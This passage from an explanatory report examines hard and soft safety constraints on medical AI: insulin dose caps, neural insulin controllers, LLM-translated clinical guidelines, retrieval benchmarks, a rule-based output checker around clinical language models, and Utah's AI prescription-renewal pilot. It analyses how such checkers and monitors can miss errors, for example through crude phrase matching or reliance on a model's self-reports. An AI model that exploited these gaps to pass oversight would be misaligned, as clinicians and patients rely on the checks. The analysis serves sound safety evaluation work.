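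The graph also did not distinguish between the two networks in Jia's study. For both, mortality was lowest at the point of agreement, even though the original network recommended a vasopressor 38% of the time and the retrained one 24%.

Better statistical methods can reduce these problems by adjusting for how ill each patient was, but they can only adjust for what somebody recorded. A doctor may have withheld a drug because of the patient's appearance or a conversation with the family, and the records may not mention either. Hospitals can run a system in "silent mode", where it produces recommendations for current patients but nobody sees them. This would show how often the system breaks a dose limit on new data, but not whether patients would live longer if doctors followed it. Only a trial that assigns patients to treatment with or without the system can measure that directly. *Artificial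 Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis*, a 2026 review, still describes most of the evidence as retrospective and says that unsupervised use will need stronger proof.

### A cap inside an insulin pump

People with type 1 diabetes make little or no insulin, the hormone that lowers blood glucose. High glucose damages the body mostly over years, while very low glucose can quickly make a person unconscious. *Artificial Pancreas and Closed-Loop Insulin Delivery* describes an automated insulin delivery system, or artificial pancreas, as a continuous glucose sensor, an insulin pump and a control algorithm working together. The algorithm reads the sensor and adjusts the pump without waiting for the user.

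Commercial insulin systems restrict what the algorithm can do. According to *Intelligent Insulin vs. Artificial Intelligence for Type 1 Diabetes*, the Control-IQ system can raise, lower or stop the background rate that a clinician has set, and can add a correction dose every hour if glucose exceeds the upper target. The review also describes the 670G pump, which has adaptive limits on insulin.

A simple cap shows the principle. The largest dose it allows is

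max(0, (G − T) / S − I)

G is the sensor's glucose reading, T the target, S the amount by which one unit of insulin lowers glucose, and I the insulin still active from earlier doses. If the reading is 250 mg/dL, the target is 110 and one unit lowers glucose by 50, the patient needs 140 / 50 = 2.8 units in total. If two units are still active, the cap allows at most 0.8 more. Without the I term, the pump could give 2.8 units now and almost as much again a few minutes later, because insulin acts slowly and the reading would hardly have changed.

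The cap is a hard constraint, but every number in it comes from either the estimated state or the specification. The table shows what happens when one of those numbers is wrong and the device still calculates 0.8.

| What is really the case | Correct maximum | What the cap allows |
|---|---|---|
| All the numbers are right | 0.8 units | 0.8 units |
| Glucose is 150, not 250 | 0 | 0.8 units |
| One unit lowers glucose by 70, not 50 | 0 | 0.8 units |
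| Three units are active, because the user injected one with a pen | 0 | 0.8 units |
| Glucose is 300, not 250 | 1.8 units | 0.8 units |

The second row is the most dangerous. In this simple arithmetic, the two active units alone would lower glucose from 150 to 50 mg/dL, below the usual lower limit of 70. The patient needs sugar, but the extra 0.8 units would lower glucose by another 40 mg/dL. In the last row, the error is harmless at first because the patient gets too little insulin and the pump can give more later.

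A rule trace would let a user who pricks a finger and measures 150 see which number was wrong, but a penalty in training leaves no such record. When the retrained sepsis network recommends a moderate dose, nobody can tell whether the penalty prevented a larger one. Jia and colleagues fitted a simpler model to the network's recommendations to see which measurements mattered most, and the score for organ failure came first. That explanation describes the policy in general but doesn't show how the penalty affected any one patient.

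*In-silico evaluation of an artificial pancreas achieving automatic glycemic control* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2023) shows how much a controller may depend on such protection. The researchers' algorithm, which was not a neural network, had performed well on a simulator of type 1 diabetes approved by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). They then tested it on 100 virtual patients with large meals and with sensor and pump errors, and found a high risk of low glucose. After they added a calculation of active insulin and a setting that adapted the controller's response, the patients spent 86% of the time in the healthy range, with a low risk of low glucose. Because the researchers made both changes together, the result does not show what the insulin calculation achieved alone.

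A cap suits insulin because giving too little is, for a while, safer than giving too much. The checker can always fall back to a dose of zero, although a patient who gets no insulin for many hours can become seriously ill. Braking is the equivalent fallback in the safe-distance formula. Vasopressors have no such fallback, because two of the four sepsis hazards are cases of giving too little and stopping the drug abruptly is dangerous. A checker for sepsis would need a lower limit as well as an upper one, and a sensor error in either direction could make it enforce the wrong dose.

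### Neural networks that control insulin

In a trial published in 2024, Kovatchev and colleagues at the University of Virginia let a neural network control insulin delivery. The network reproduces the behaviour of an existing controller that used model predictive control, which predicts future glucose with a model of the body, compares possible insulin doses and picks the best. This takes a lot of computing, but the network needs only about a sixth as much, so it could run on the small processor in a pump.

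This makes the network easier to check than one for sepsis, because its developers can run the original controller on any input and compare the two doses. There is no reference answer for a patient with sepsis.

Fifteen adults used both controllers in random order, for 20 hours, while staying in a hotel. Their blood sugar was in the target range 86% of the time with the network and 87% with the original, according to the University of Virginia's *Adding AI to Artificial Pancreas Enhances Efficiency, Study Finds* (2024). Participants were supervised and swapped their usual Control-IQ system for a research pump and an experimental software platform, according to the trial's registration as copied by MedPath, a clinical trials listing site.

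Supervision was therefore one safety layer. The university's account does not describe any dose limits between the network and the pump, or report how many doses such limits changed. The result applies to the whole arrangement and is weak evidence of what the network would do alone. It also covers only 300 hours, 20 for each of 15 people. Even if nothing dangerous happened, standard statistical methods could not rule out a rate of one dangerous event per 100 hours, or about one every four days.

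US regulation separates permission to test a device from permission to sell it. According to the trial protocol, *Adaptive Motif-Based Control (AMBC)* (2023), both controllers are investigational devices, and the original had already received an investigational device exemption, which allows researchers to test an unapproved device on people. Control-IQ, which grew out of earlier research at the same university, has FDA approval for people with type 1 diabetes aged two and over. That approval does not cover the neural controller, which the university says patients cannot use until researchers have done further work.

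In another trial, reported in *Enabling fully automated insulin delivery through meal detection and size estimation*, a system detected meals and recommended insulin for them, and the participant and the clinical team agreed on the final dose before the pump delivered it. They changed the recommendation for 54.5% of correctly detected meals, which added work, but lowered it only once, by 1.5 units. The trial therefore shows little about how the system would behave without their review.

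The Virginia group tested its next network in users' homes. In the trial reported in *Miniaturized Neural Networks for Deploying Fully Closed Loop Insulin Delivery Systems* (Pryor et al., 2025), six adults spent a week with a system called AIDANET and a week with their usual treatment. Time in range was 66.4% with AIDANET and 63.3% with usual treatment. Time below 70 mg/dL was also higher with AIDANET, at 1.6% compared with 0.9%, or about 23 minutes a day compared with 13. With six people, neither difference is reliable. Nobody had a serious adverse event. A larger home trial began in September 2025, and PlainTrial's *AIDANET At Home Study* gives a target of 40 participants and an expected finish in July 2026.

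*Clinical Effectiveness, Safety, and Implementation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Insulin Management Systems*, a 2026 review, reports that in 99% of cases, the small automatic doses from AIDANET's miniature network were within 0.0317 units of the original algorithm's. The doses never differed when glucose was below 70 mg/dL. If one unit of insulin lowers glucose by 50 mg/dL, a 0.0317-unit difference changes it by less than 2 mg/dL. But if the system gave a dose every five minutes and always erred in the same direction, an hour of doses could change glucose by up to 19 mg/dL. The comparison also gives no upper bound on the difference for the remaining 1% of doses. A cap on active insulin would address both problems because it limits the accumulated total and applies to every dose.

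## Turning clinical guidelines into rules a machine can apply

A cap on insulin is one line of arithmetic, but most written rules in medicine are sentences, which someone has to translate into logic before software can apply them. In England and Wales, the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) publishes guidelines on which tests and treatments doctors should offer to which patients. In *Automatic Conversion of NICE Guidelines to an Executable Computational Model*, Gupta, Prociuk and colleagues (2026) used a large language model to do the translation. People wrote the rules that networks had to follow in the driving and dosing cases, but here a network writes the rules, so the main risk is that they don't match what NICE meant.

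### One recommendation as a logic program

Gupta and colleagues translated the guidelines into answer set programming, a language for writing rules from which a general-purpose program, called a solver, derives conclusions. A rule has a head and a body, separated by ":-", and the head holds if everything in the body holds.

NICE advises doctors to consider an urgent CT scan for people aged 60 or over who have lost weight and have at least one of seven other symptoms. The translated rule looks like this, with five of the seven symptoms left out:

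```
consider("CT", "urgent") :-
    age(X), X >= 60,
    have("weight loss"),
    1 { have("back pain"); have("nausea"); ... } 7.
```

The last line requires one to seven of the listed symptoms. For a 64-year-old with weight loss and back pain, the solver receives three facts. These satisfy the rule's body, so the solver derives that the doctor should consider an urgent CT scan. It can also produce a rule trace, which lists the rule and the facts behind the conclusion.

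The body of a rule can contain "not". One rule offers a CT scan of the pancreas to people with pancreatic abnormalities and "not" jaundice. The solver treats this last condition as met whenever it has no fact recording jaundice in the patient. A new fact can therefore cancel an earlier conclusion. Ishay and Lee (2026), in *LLMs as ASP Programmers*, prefer this kind of logic to those that can't represent conclusions with exceptions. It suits medicine, where exceptions are common, but it makes gaps in the record dangerous. If nobody recorded a patient's jaundice, the solver proceeds as if a doctor had checked and found none. Gupta and colleagues say that clinicians would have to distinguish between absent, unknown and ruled-out findings.

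### Translation in three steps

People have translated clinical guidelines into computer-readable formats such as Arden Syntax and PROforma since at least the 1990s, but few of these versions came into wide use. Each one took a lot of skilled work. *Rapid translation of clinical guidelines into executable knowledge* describes how an experienced PROforma modeller worked with specialists in public health and primary care to model early COVID-19 guidance. In *2023 MCBK global meeting*, Scott, McCay and Rowark describe a 2022–23 NICE project that took two in-person workshops and fortnightly calls to convert one section of one guideline, on drugs for type 2 diabetes. The team still had to show that the result was useful in practice. The number of formats also grew, and hospitals store the same facts in different ways. *Automation of Living Clinical Practice Guideline Development*, a 2026 review,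 cites a comparison of six formats and a separate tool for matching a guideline's terms to each hospital's records.

Gupta and colleagues ran their method, D2K ("data to knowledge"), with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. The model first lists the medical terms in the guideline, such as diseases, symptoms and scans. It then lists the relations it needs between them, such as "have", "offer" and "consider". Finally, it writes rules using only those terms and relations. Clinicians can inspect and correct each list before a mistake reaches the rules.

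The prompt for every step contained the same six worked examples, all from the pancreatic cancer guidance. The CT recommendation above was one of them, so the prompt already included a correct translation of it. The researchers reused the same examples for lung cancer, which makes lung cancer the fairer test.

The researchers also tried two simpler methods. The model failed to write valid programs without any examples, but with the examples and no intermediate lists, it wrote valid rules in a single step. Three clinicians independently compared every rule from the staged and single-step methods with the original recommendation. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa (1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance), ranged from 0.72 to 0.86.

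For pancreatic cancer, the staged method produced 40 rules and did better than the single step. Most of the translations were correct. For lung cancer, it produced 56 rules, and the clinicians judged 54.8% of the translations correct, compared with 58.2% for the single step. This difference was not statistically significant, but the test compared only three reviewers' averages for each method and could easily have missed a real difference. The paper's claim that the staged method did better on both guidelines therefore does not hold for accuracy on lung cancer.

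Staging left fewer lung recommendations untranslated. Gupta and colleagues count this as an advantage because a reviewer can correct a flawed rule more easily than notice a missing one. That advantage applies only while somebody is reviewing the rules, because in use a flawed rule can give wrong advice where a missing one would give none.

### Twenty test patients

To test the pancreatic rules, oncologists wrote 20 short case descriptions. A language model turned each description into facts, and the solver applied the rules. Across the 20 cases, the program gave 59 of the 77 recommendations that were due (76.6%) and 7 that were not, so 89.4% of its recommendations were right. The F1 score, which combines these two percentages, was 82.5%.

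The program never gave recommendation 1.1.5, which was due in seven cases and accounts for 7 of the 18 omissions. This consistent failure suggests a systematic mismatch, although Gupta and colleagues attribute most errors to wrong or missing patient facts rather than to the rules. Even a difference in wording could cause such a mismatch. In the paper's prompts, the list of terms contains "unclear diagnosis" but the finished rule contains "diagnosis unclear", and a solver treats these as two unrelated facts.

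The cases triggered only about 64% of the rules, so the rest remain untested on patients. Gupta and colleagues conclude that the system is not ready for clinical use.

### What the translation loses

The most common error was a plausible rule with a detail missing. Some rules left out the word "urgent", and one called for surveillance without naming the disease to look for. The CT rule also leaves out NICE's two-week time limit for the scan and the option of an urgent ultrasound if CT is not available. The clinicians could mark an incomplete rule as "still clinically effective", but a missing "urgent" could delay a cancer diagnosis.

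The model also handled the order of events poorly. NICE recommends a CT scan before doctors drain a blocked bile duct, and the model consistently failed to represent the drainage as a separate step. Other recommendations do not fit the format. "Every cancer alliance should have a system of rapid access to PET-CT scanning" is about organising a service and doesn't apply to an individual patient. *MedGuideX* (2026), which converts guidelines into short computer programs, discards any recommendation that it can't express as a condition and an action. The remaining rules may all be valid, but they leave out part of the guideline.

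NICE writes "offer" when the evidence clearly supports an action and "consider" when the balance is closer and the doctor and patient have more choice. The solver processes both words only as labels, so hospital software that turned every conclusion into the same alert would give both kinds of recommendation equal force.

A prohibition can lose its stated purpose when it is translated into a rule. NICE advises against using endoscopic ultrasound, in which a doctor passes a probe down the throat, to detect pancreatic cancer in people with hereditary pancreatitis. The prompts express this advice as a rule with an empty head, which rules out any answer that offers the procedure to such a patient. The rule omits the purpose of detecting cancer, so it also forbids the procedure for any other reason. If a second rule required the procedure for the same patient, the solver would find no consistent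 answer and return no recommendations, even on unrelated matters.

The study covered one disease at a time, and no such contradiction appeared. But many patients have several diseases, each with its own guideline. When two ordinary rules give incompatible advice, the solver lists both unless someone has specified which rule takes priority, as the rulebooks for self-driving cars do. *More Reasoning Is Not Always Better* (2026) mentions one of that year's new solvers, which handles conflicts between guidelines.

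Guidelines also change. NICE updated its guidance on suspected cancer in January and April 2026, between the paper's submission and final revision. The translated rules carry NICE's recommendation numbers, so a maintainer can find the affected ones, but somebody has to translate them again and clinicians have to review the result. Until then, the program will apply the old advice, and its trace will accurately record how it did so.

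Gupta and colleagues suggest that NICE could run the method on draft guidelines to find vague recommendations, because one that the model omits or garbles may be unclear to human readers too.

### Giving the model the text instead

Another approach leaves the guideline as prose. In retrieval-augmented generation, software splits the guideline into passages, finds those most relevant to a question and adds them to the language model's prompt. The model can still contradict these passages, just as it can contradict a guideline written into its instructions, so they are only a soft constraint unless something checks the answer afterwards.

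Vollmer, Schorn and colleagues (2026), in *A Self-Controlled Benchmark of Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Large Language Models*, measured the effect of retrieval with a 156-page German guideline on cancer of the mouth. They put 50 questions to five models, each with and without five retrieved passages. Another language model, Claude Sonnet 5, judged the answers against reference answers from the guideline. It counted an answer as a hallucination if it contradicted the reference or established knowledge, or invented specifics.

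| Model | Hallucinations without the guideline | Hallucinations with it | Change in accuracy (scale of 1 to 5) | Resolvable citations with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 26% | 2% | +0.36 | 65% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 36% | 4% | +0.94 | 52% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 64% | 4% | +0.86 | 51% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 58% | 6% | +0.72 | 59% |
| GPT-5 | 28% | 4% | +0.30 | 89% |
| All five | 42% | 4% | +0.64 | – |

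Hallucinations fell sharply in all five models, but the accuracy gains were not statistically significant for DeepSeek and GPT-5, which were already the most accurate. When the researchers gave DeepSeek exactly the right section of the guideline, its hallucinations fell to zero, so some of the remaining errors come from the search for that section.

A resolvable citation points to a place in the retrieved text that a reader can look up. Without the guideline, the rate of resolvable citations was necessarily 0%, because a model can't cite a passage it never received. The increase to 51–89% shows how often a reader can trace an answer to its source, but it is only weak evidence about whether the answer is more accurate.

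Three surgeons also rated the answers, but the attempt to blind them failed. The researchers had removed all citations to hide which answers used the guideline, yet the surgeons guessed correctly 98.5% of the time. Their ratings may therefore reflect what they expected of each method. The automated judge was not told which answers used the guideline, and its scores closely matched the surgeons', but this is weak support because the judge may have the same bias.

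It is also uncertain how much hallucinations fell. In an earlier round, surgeons using a similar definition found hallucinations in only 1.3% of Mistral's answers without the guideline, while the automated judge later found them in 36%. Vollmer and colleagues say the two rounds are not directly comparable. There is better evidence that hallucinations did fall, because the judge found a similar drop, from 40% to 4%, with a second guideline.

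### Tests against a guideline and a tumour board

Doctors often ask a general chatbot about a guideline without supplying the text. Willson, Thind and colleagues tested how chatbots handle this in *Safety in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), using the 2025 American guidelines on blood thinners and regional anaesthesia. A patient has to stop taking a blood thinner long enough before an injection near the spine, because bleeding there can permanently damage the nerves. In March 2026 the researchers described 25 invented patients to ChatGPT 5.3 and Gemini 3.1 and asked when each patient should stop and restart the drug.

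| Answer | ChatGPT | Gemini |
|---|---|---|
| Matches the guideline | 64% | 62% |
| Too short, so dangerous | 20% | 12% |
| Too long | 0% | 22% |
| No specific time | 16% | 4% |

With 50 answers per model, the difference in dangerous errors was not statistically significant. Times that are too long are also risky, because a patient off blood thinners can develop a clot. Three reviewers entered the same questions separately, and Gemini's answers varied significantly between reviewers. Explicit rules would always give the same time for the same drug, dose and kidney function. The researchers had asked both chatbots beforehand whether they knew the 2025 edition, but a user can't easily tell whether a chatbot has consulted the text.

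*Assessment of Large Language Models in Colorectal Cancer Multidisciplinary Tumor Board Decision-Making* (Farzaliyeva, Ramazanoglu and colleagues, 2026) compared models' treatment choices with those of a tumour board, a meeting of specialists who decide on a patient's treatment together. For 300 patients with bowel cancer, Gemini 2.5, with an American treatment guideline in its prompt, chose the same type of treatment as the board in 85.0% of cases. MedGemma, a smaller model trained on medical data, had no guideline in its prompt and matched the board in 70.3% or 73.5% of cases, depending on a setting that controls randomness. Two senior board members, who did not know which model had written each recommendation, judged 2.3% of Gemini's recommendations harmful and 12.3–14.7% of MedGemma's. The comparison can't show how much the guideline contributed, because the models also differ.

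The overall figures don't show how serious some of the disagreements were. The board chose surgery or another procedure for nine patients. Gemini agreed on three and recommended palliative chemotherapy, which aims to control a cancer rather than cure it, for the other six. The board chose to monitor 84 patients without treatment, but MedGemma recommended chemotherapy for more than half of them.

The first study compared recommendations with the guideline and the second compared them with the board's decisions, so the same recommendation could pass the first test and fail the second. This would happen if the specialists departed from the guideline for a good reason and the model followed it. Neither study measured patient outcomes.

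### What a clinician can verify

A citation lets a doctor open the guideline and check that the passage exists and supports the answer. The citation does not show whether the search missed an exception in another passage. In the German study, the search found the right section for 92% of questions.

A rule trace lets the doctor spot a wrong fact, such as back pain that the 64-year-old does not have. But here a language model wrote both the rule and the facts, so the trace is an exact record of only the solver's last step. It also lists only the rules that fired, so it would not have shown a doctor the 18 recommendations that the program omitted in the test cases.

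Even a correct citation or trace can't show that the guideline fits the patient. If the 64-year-old lost weight by dieting and hurt their back moving furniture, an urgent scan for cancer may be unnecessary, even though the facts are true, the rule translates the guideline fairly and the cited passage is real. The rule would recommend nothing for a 58-year-old with the same symptoms and no such explanation, although a doctor might be more worried about this patient. Farzaliyeva and colleagues found this kind of weakness in MedGemma, whose recommendations often followed the general principles of guidelines but were poorly adapted to the individual patient.

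## A rule-based checker around clinical language models

Citations and rule traces leave the checking to the doctor, but software can do some of it before anyone sees the answer. In *Deployment protocol and base model jointly determine residual risk*, Wu, Nagori and Kamaleswaran (2026) put a checker around five language models and counted how often their answers to clinical questions broke its rules. The study, from Duke University, is a preprint and has not been peer reviewed. Counting rule violations is unusual in this field. In *Safety-Oriented Evaluation of Large Language Models in Health Care*, Matsuoka, Takahashi and colleagues (2026) found that 143 of 247 evaluations measured accuracy, while only 17 looked at robustness and 11 at whether readers could verify the answers.

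### Five gates

With each answer, the model must fill in a "safety card", a form with seven fields in JSON, a standard text format for data. One field classifies the answer by how clinically specific it is, from A0 (least) to A7 (most). A2 is general education, A5 is advice to seek care, A6 is a treatment recommendation and A7 is a diagnosis. The other fields cover the model's confidence, missing information, risks, whether a clinician should take over, which tools the model used (such as a search of the patient's record), and whose record it opened.

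The checker applies 15 fixed rules and contains no trained network, so the same output always gets the same verdict. One rule limits the number of repair attempts, and the other 14 belong to five gates.

| Gate | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Schema | The card is valid JSON with all seven fields. |
| Authority | Patients receive no treatment recommendation or diagnosis directly. Advice to seek care says so explicitly. The text contains no treatment or diagnosis that the card fails to declare. |
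| Completeness | The model doesn't recommend treatment or diagnose while required information is missing. It escalates when its confidence is low, asks or escalates when facts conflict, and notes when data may be out of date. |
| Tool | Any record the model opened belongs to the current patient. A treatment recommendation or diagnosis has support from at least one source that a tool retrieved. |
| Metamorphic | When the same case has less information or contains a contradiction, the answer becomes more cautious, not less. |

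Several of these rules depend on the model's output about itself. The low-confidence rule, for example, misses errors the model makes with high confidence. Here part of the estimated state that the checker uses comes from the model, whereas in the painkiller example the patient's weight came from a separate record.

The rules that check the text are crude. The checker looks for one of 14 phrases to confirm that an answer tells the patient to seek care. If "seek medical care" is on the list, the sentence "you do not need to seek medical care" would pass. The metamorphic gate works only when it has two versions of a case to compare. A benchmark can supply both, but a hospital would have to create the second version for each patient.

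### One answer from draft to release

Suppose a patient writes that their ankles have swollen since they started taking 10 mg of amlodipine for high blood pressure. The model drafts a reply explaining that swelling is a common side effect and telling the patient to cut the dose to 5 mg. It labels the reply A2, general education.

The card is valid, so the schema gate passes it. The authority gate searches the text for treatment content, finds a dose that doesn't belong in general education, and flags the text for repair. The checker then instructs the model to correct the violation. If the new draft explains the side effect and suggests asking a doctor about the dose, it passes every gate and the patient receives it.

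The model might instead keep the dose and relabel the reply A6, a treatment recommendation. The card would then describe the text correctly, but the authority gate doesn't allow A6 replies to go to patients. The checker tries one more repair and then escalates. With hand-off, the patient sees a fixed message such as "Please consult your healthcare provider", and a clinician should take over the case. Without hand-off, the patient receives the reply, including the dose.

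Opening another patient's record is the one violation the checker does not try to repair. If the model has done this, the checker blocks the output at once, because an action on the wrong patient may be impossible to undo.

### Violations with and without hand-off

Wu and colleagues tested four small open models and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 on two sets of 200 scenarios. Experts and GPT-5.2 wrote one set, which covers eight kinds of harm equally, including missed emergencies, unsafe drug combinations and overconfident answers. The other set draws on hospital records. The researchers ran each model without the checker, with blocking only, with repair, and with repair plus recovery prompts that guide the model back to the required format.

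The researchers scored each supervised version twice, once with hand-off, where the fixed message replaced every blocked or escalated output, and once using the model's own output. No clinician took over any cases, so the study measures how many hand-offs would occur but not how well they would go.

These are the results on the written scenarios with repair and recovery prompts.

| Model | Violations without the checker | Violations with hand-off | Answers released | Violations if blocked and escalated outputs count | Violations without hand-off |
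|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 7B | 65.0% | 2.5% | 51.5% | 49.5% | 49.5% |
| Llama 8B | 62.5% | 1.0% | 65.0% | 35.0% | 35.0% |
| Meditron 7B | 24.0% | 3.5% | 81.0% | 20.5% | 20.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 11.0% | 0.0% | 98.5% | 1.5% | 0.5% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 6.5% | 1.0% | 99.5% | 1.5% | 1.0% |

According to the abstract, violations with hand-off never exceeded 6%, and the highest figure in the main results is 4.0%. Qwen and Sonnet look almost equally safe by this measure, but a hospital would need clinicians for nearly half of its cases if it used Qwen, compared with about one in 70 if it used Sonnet.

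The abstract also gives a range of 0–50% for violations without hand-off, but this holds only for each model's best configuration. Qwen reached 79.5% with repair but no recovery prompts, and 82% with blocking alone.

The percentages with hand-off also include the fixed messages in the total. With repair but no recovery prompts, Qwen's violation rate was 3.0%, or 6 of 200 cases, but the checker released only 43 answers. If all six violations were among those 43, then 14% of the model's answers that reached users broke a rule.

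### Why malformed outputs could not be repaired

Many of Qwen's failures were formatting errors rather than medical ones. In 88 of the 200 written scenarios, its safety card was not valid JSON or lacked a required field. The repair step needs a card that the software can read. Without one, the checker can only prompt the same model again for the format it just failed to produce. Only 4.9% of Qwen's 103 repair attempts ended in a released answer. Sonnet always produced a valid card, and 95.5% of its 22 attempts succeeded.

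Llama's results contradict Wu and colleagues' conclusion that success at repair determines how well a model does without hand-off. Llama succeeded in 95.5% of its repairs and Meditron in only 43.8%, yet without hand-off 34.5% of Llama's outputs broke a rule, compared with 13.0% of Meditron's. This is because the checker blocked 69 of Llama's 200 outputs without trying to repair them. Only failing the patient-identity rule leads to such a block, so Llama must have failed that rule in about a third of cases.

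A fine-tuning experiment shows how much the violation rate can depend on output format. The researchers fine-tuned Llama on 1,920 examples with correct safety cards and tested it on three benchmarks. Without the checker, violations rose on all three, in one case from 12.7% to 51.0%, because the extra training had disrupted the model's ability to write valid JSON. After they added 400 examples of correct formatting, that rate fell to 4.7%. According to Wu and colleagues, the model's clinical reasoning stayed intact throughout. The fourfold rise in violations therefore would not have made patients four times as likely to come to harm.

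### Why the rate fell to zero

The largest test used Llama 70B and 2,935 scenarios derived from 645 patient encounters at three hospital sites in Atlanta and Colorado. Without the checker, 24.9% of outputs broke a rule. With repair and hand-off, the violation rate was 0.0%, and the checker released 98.0% of the answers. Without hand-off, the violation rate was 2.4%. Llama 8B also reached 0.0% with hand-off, but the checker released only about 36% of its answers. Without hand-off, about 65% of its outputs broke a rule.

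The 0.0% follows almost entirely from how the researchers measured it. They scored the delivered outputs with the same rules that had filtered them, and the fixed message breaks none of those rules. As in the painkiller example, the rate after the checker would be zero for any network, even one that produced only gibberish. The small rates above zero in the other tests may come from the metamorphic rules that flag an output for review without stopping it.

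The 2.4% rate without hand-off is more informative, because the model could have failed. It shows that Llama 70B can nearly always satisfy the rules within two repairs. But repair may not account for the whole fall from 24.9%. When the checker only blocks and there is no hand-off, the researchers score the model's original output, so the rate should have stayed at 24.9%, but it was 8.7%. The main text doesn't explain the difference. The model may have received different instructions when the checker was on.

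Wu and colleagues also ran Llama 8B on HealthBench Hard, a set of 1,000 difficult medical conversations with scoring criteria written by physicians. With the checker and hand-off, the rate of rule violations was again 0.0%, but the answers scored only 0.02 to 0.07 out of 1 when another language model graded them on the physicians' criteria.

### What a physician found in the released answers

One emergency physician reviewed 50 outputs from the large test without knowing the checker's verdicts. The checker had released 30 of them and intercepted 20.

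The physician rated 5 of the 30 released answers as potentially harmful, two of them at the highest severity. The errors included a misread laboratory result, a missed neurological emergency and an unsuitable drug. The checker had no rule against any of these. It can confirm that a model opened the correct patient's record before recommending a drug, but it can't confirm that the drug is suitable.

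None of the 20 intercepted outputs seemed harmful to the physician, but all of them lacked critical information. This was inevitable because the physician saw only the fixed message that had replaced each answer. The review therefore can't show how many interceptions prevented harm and how many withheld a good answer. The physician also reviewed no answers from the model running without the checker, so we can't tell whether the checker made the released answers any safer.

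The physician judged five of the 30 answers potentially harmful, a rate of 16.7% with a 95% confidence interval of 7.3% to 33.6%. If a hospital released 1,000 such answers a day, between 73 and 336 of them could be potentially harmful. The interval accounts for chance in which 30 answers the physician saw, but not for disagreement between reviewers. A second reviewer who thought two of the five were harmless would lower the rate to 10%, and one who objected to three more would raise it to 27%. Wu and colleagues call the review exploratory and note that even trained experts often disagree about such ratings.

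### A system that takes histories but gives no advice

Another way to limit a clinical language model is to narrow its job. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett et al., 2025) describes a version of AMIE, Google's research system for medical conversations, that may question patients but may not give them a diagnosis or any recommendation tailored to them. After the conversation, the system writes a case summary with a proposed diagnosis and plan, and drafts a message to the patient. A primary care physician edits these and decides whether to send the message.

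The checker is another language model. It compares each reply with a written definition and examples of medical advice before the patient sees it, and revises the reply up to three times if necessary. As with Waymo's validation layer, the guarantee is only as reliable as the network that does the checking.

Google's researchers tested the system in 60 scenarios with actors scripted to ask questions, including about their diagnosis. Two groups of clinicians, one of early-career physicians and the other of nurse practitioners and physician assistants, worked under the same restriction.

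| | AMIE | Nurse practitioners and physician assistants | Early-career physicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultations without individual advice | 90.0% | 91.7% | 71.7% |
| Correct first diagnosis after review | 81.7% | 63.3% | 53.3% |
| Patient messages that the overseeing physician accepted, with or without edits | 93.3% | 93.3% | 80.0% |

AMIE broke the rule in 6 of the 60 consultations. Independent physicians judged compliance, not the language model that did the filtering, so the filtering did not guarantee a low figure. This result is therefore better evidence than the 0.0% in the Duke study, even though it looks worse.

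The physicians who oversaw AMIE spent about 40% less time on a case than physicians in an earlier study spent on a full consultation by text. But independent evaluators approved of the overseeing physician's decision in only 50.0% of AMIE's cases. When they disapproved, it was mostly because the physician had not edited the notes properly. In 21.7% of cases, the edits made the diagnosis worse.

Vedadi and colleagues acknowledge that the test probably understates how well the clinicians perform, since they don't normally work under this restriction. Actors played the patients, so the study measured no health outcomes.

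### A fixed list of drugs in Utah

Since January 2026, patients in Utah have been able to renew prescriptions through an AI system made by Doctronic. *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that US law doesn't strictly allow this, but the state waived its requirements and the FDA signalled that it would not intervene.

The limits are in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which both sides signed in October 2025. The system may renew only drugs on a fixed list of about 190, for 30, 60 or 90 days. It may not start a treatment, change one, or renew a controlled substance. Patients prove their identity and photograph the label or bottle. The system then looks for a more recent prescription in Surescripts, an electronic prescription network, and passes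 the case to a doctor if the dose or schedule has changed.

Ordinary software can check most of these limits exactly. It is harder to check whether the drug is still right for the patient, and for that the system relies on an interview about side effects, other medicines, new illnesses and recent tests. The list includes apixaban, a blood thinner that can cause serious bleeding, and flecainide, a heart-rhythm drug that can be dangerous after a heart attack. A patient who had a heart attack last month and doesn't mention it could request flecainide without breaking any rule about the list, the dose or the duration. In May 2026, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy considered in its *Policy Memorandum* (2026) whether to require access to patients' health records. The American College of Physicians opposes letting an AI system approve a renewal without a physician's review, arguing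 that a renewal can be a chance to notice a worsening condition.

The agreement reduces that review in stages. Doctors check every renewal for the first 250 patients before it goes to the pharmacy. For the next 1,000 patients, they check every renewal after it has gone to the pharmacy, and from then on they check 5–10% of renewals a month. In October 2026 a doctor still had to approve each renewal, according to Origo's *Már gyógyszert is felírhat a mesterséges intelligencia, de hol az orvos?* (2026).

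TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports on the first five months. The system recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of those recommendations. For the other 9%, they wanted more information, such as a laboratory result. The system escalated the remaining 28% of cases, and doctors found 31% of these escalations too cautious. Out of 100 requests, the system would have renewed about six that a doctor wanted to look into further and escalated about nine unnecessarily, in the doctors' view.

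Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports a higher agreement rate, 97%, which counts a renewal as appropriate if either of two doctors approved it. The second doctor reviewed only the cases the first had questioned, so the second review could raise the rate but not lower it. The sample was small, and the reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians. The state has since started an independent review.

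The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reports no serious safety incidents and no robust evidence of benefit after about three months. A doctor had approved every renewal, so the absence of incidents is little evidence of how safe the system is alone. Outside testers also found possible weaknesses when users try to trick the system. The state considers harm to ordinary users unlikely and says that hard stops prevent the system from dispensing controlled substances without authorisation.

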